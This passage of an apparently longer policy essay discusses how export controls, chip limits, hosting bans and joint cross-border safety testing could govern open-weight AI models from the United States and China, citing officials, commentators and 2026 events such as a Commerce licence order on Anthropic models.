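| China's Interim Measures | The service provider | Before a public service opens | A service that could influence public opinion | Binding |
| TC260's recommendations | Developers and open-source communities | No fixed point | Open-source development | Guidance |

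### What export controls can reach

If the United States passed the MONITOR Act and Z.ai published its next model without asking for approval, American companies would probably want to use it. Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and Alibaba's Qwen family was the basis for about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face.

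Export controls instead limit what leaves the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still reduce the danger, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Publishing a model's weights removes the most obvious chokepoint, because US export law generally does not cover technology that anyone can get freely. Gomes points out that a January 2025 rule controlling the weights of some closed models excluded published weights. The Trump administration has not enforced that rule, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

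Controls have more effect while the weights are still private. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

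The same kind of order could stop an American open-weight release. Posting weights online offers them to every foreign person at once, so under a licence requirement the developer could not publish without the government's permission. Meta or Thinking Machines could therefore face a form of pre-release approval even if Congress passed no new law. But the June order came in an unpublished letter, so developers that have not seen the criteria cannot plan their tests around them, and outsiders cannot judge whether the government applied them fairly.

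Such controls would do nothing about a model trained in Beijing. An article in Just Security, a website on national security law, argues that simply shutting down American open-weight development would redirect the world towards Chinese models. Another Just Security article objects that controls would do little about misuse at home and would end open access by forcing developers to identify everyone who downloads a model. These objections are strong against restricting every American open-weight model but weaker against withholding one that has failed a test, because releasing it would give attackers a more dangerous model than they already have.

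Governments can also restrict chips, which developers need to train large models. But these limits slow down a medical model as much as a hacking model, and some chips still get through. The Straits Times reports that US officials have accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. Chip controls can give defenders more time, but they cannot replace a decision about a particular model.

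### Keeping Chinese models out

Some US officials have considered limiting the use of Chinese models instead. Lawfare reported in September that the ideas included making companies liable for hosting these models. The motives were mixed, and much of the anger was about the alleged distillation of American models, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Banning models by country of origin would be a poor safety rule. It would remove harmless models along with dangerous ones, and a ban in July would have kept GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face's investigators. A rule against hosting any model that failed an assessment, wherever it came from, would be easier to defend.

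MacCarthy thinks such a rule could work because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach those companies. He therefore rejects the argument that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. Ordinary businesses would find a banned model about as unattractive as anything else sold on the dark web.

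MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary businesses and casual offenders. The largest models also need so many chips that a ban covering cloud companies would inconvenience some serious criminals. It would do much less to stop people from sharing small models privately and running them at home, or to stop a foreign intelligence agency with its own machines. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies and customers remain a problem that American law alone cannot solve.

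The EU faces the same difficulty, even though its law covers foreign developers. The law lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could fine a Chinese company that sells services in Europe, and the company might comply to keep its customers. But the Commission would have little leverage over a company with no European business.

Only China can readily stop a Chinese developer before it publishes a model. According to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, China's commerce ministry was reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July, possibly including limits on sending model weights abroad. The podcast describes Beijing as balancing competitiveness, security and control. A formal proposal for new export controls followed. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke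 reads this as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so yet.

Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro in November. If China later restricts weights, it may do so to keep a commercial advantage, and could then withhold a safe model while allowing a dangerous one. The controls would protect other countries only if they were based on what a model could do.

### Testing across borders

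Governments can test a foreign model without any authority over its developer. CAISI has assessed DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models, and American and British testers jointly examined Kimi K3. They could do much of this work because the models were public or available as a service. For the same reason, the results often come too late to affect a model's publication.

An agreement to test models before release would fix this only if China took part. Amodei concedes this, and MacCarthy thinks cooperation is feasible if it stays narrow and technical. He notes that the US and Chinese governments already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. They also share an interest in preventing biological attacks, since a pathogen designed with a Chinese model could kill people in China as easily as in the United States. Cooperation on hacking would be harder, because both governments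 may want the same abilities for their own intelligence agencies.

MacCarthy would make safety tests a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. The United States could then offer China something in return for cooperation. He thinks it gave up that bargaining power by exempting open weights. Losing the American market would matter to Moonshot, which sells access to its models, but less to a developer that wanted influence more than revenue.

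Countries could begin without agreeing on every rule. Each could test its own developers' models by a shared method and tell the others whether a model had crossed an agreed limit, without handing over the weights or the most sensitive test questions. Other governments would still need a way to check the result, perhaps by sending observers or running part of the test themselves. A classified American benchmark is a poor basis for a shared method, because Chinese testers could not use it.

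Past diplomacy gives limited grounds for optimism. Özcan and colleagues report that the 2025 AI summit in Paris produced a declaration in favour of open-source AI that did not address the particular risks of advanced models. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and the UK did not sign.

Joint testers would also have to work faster than CAISI did on GLM-5.2, or start before a model's launch. Before launch, only the developer has the model, so China would have to require its companies to hand models over early or persuade them to do so.
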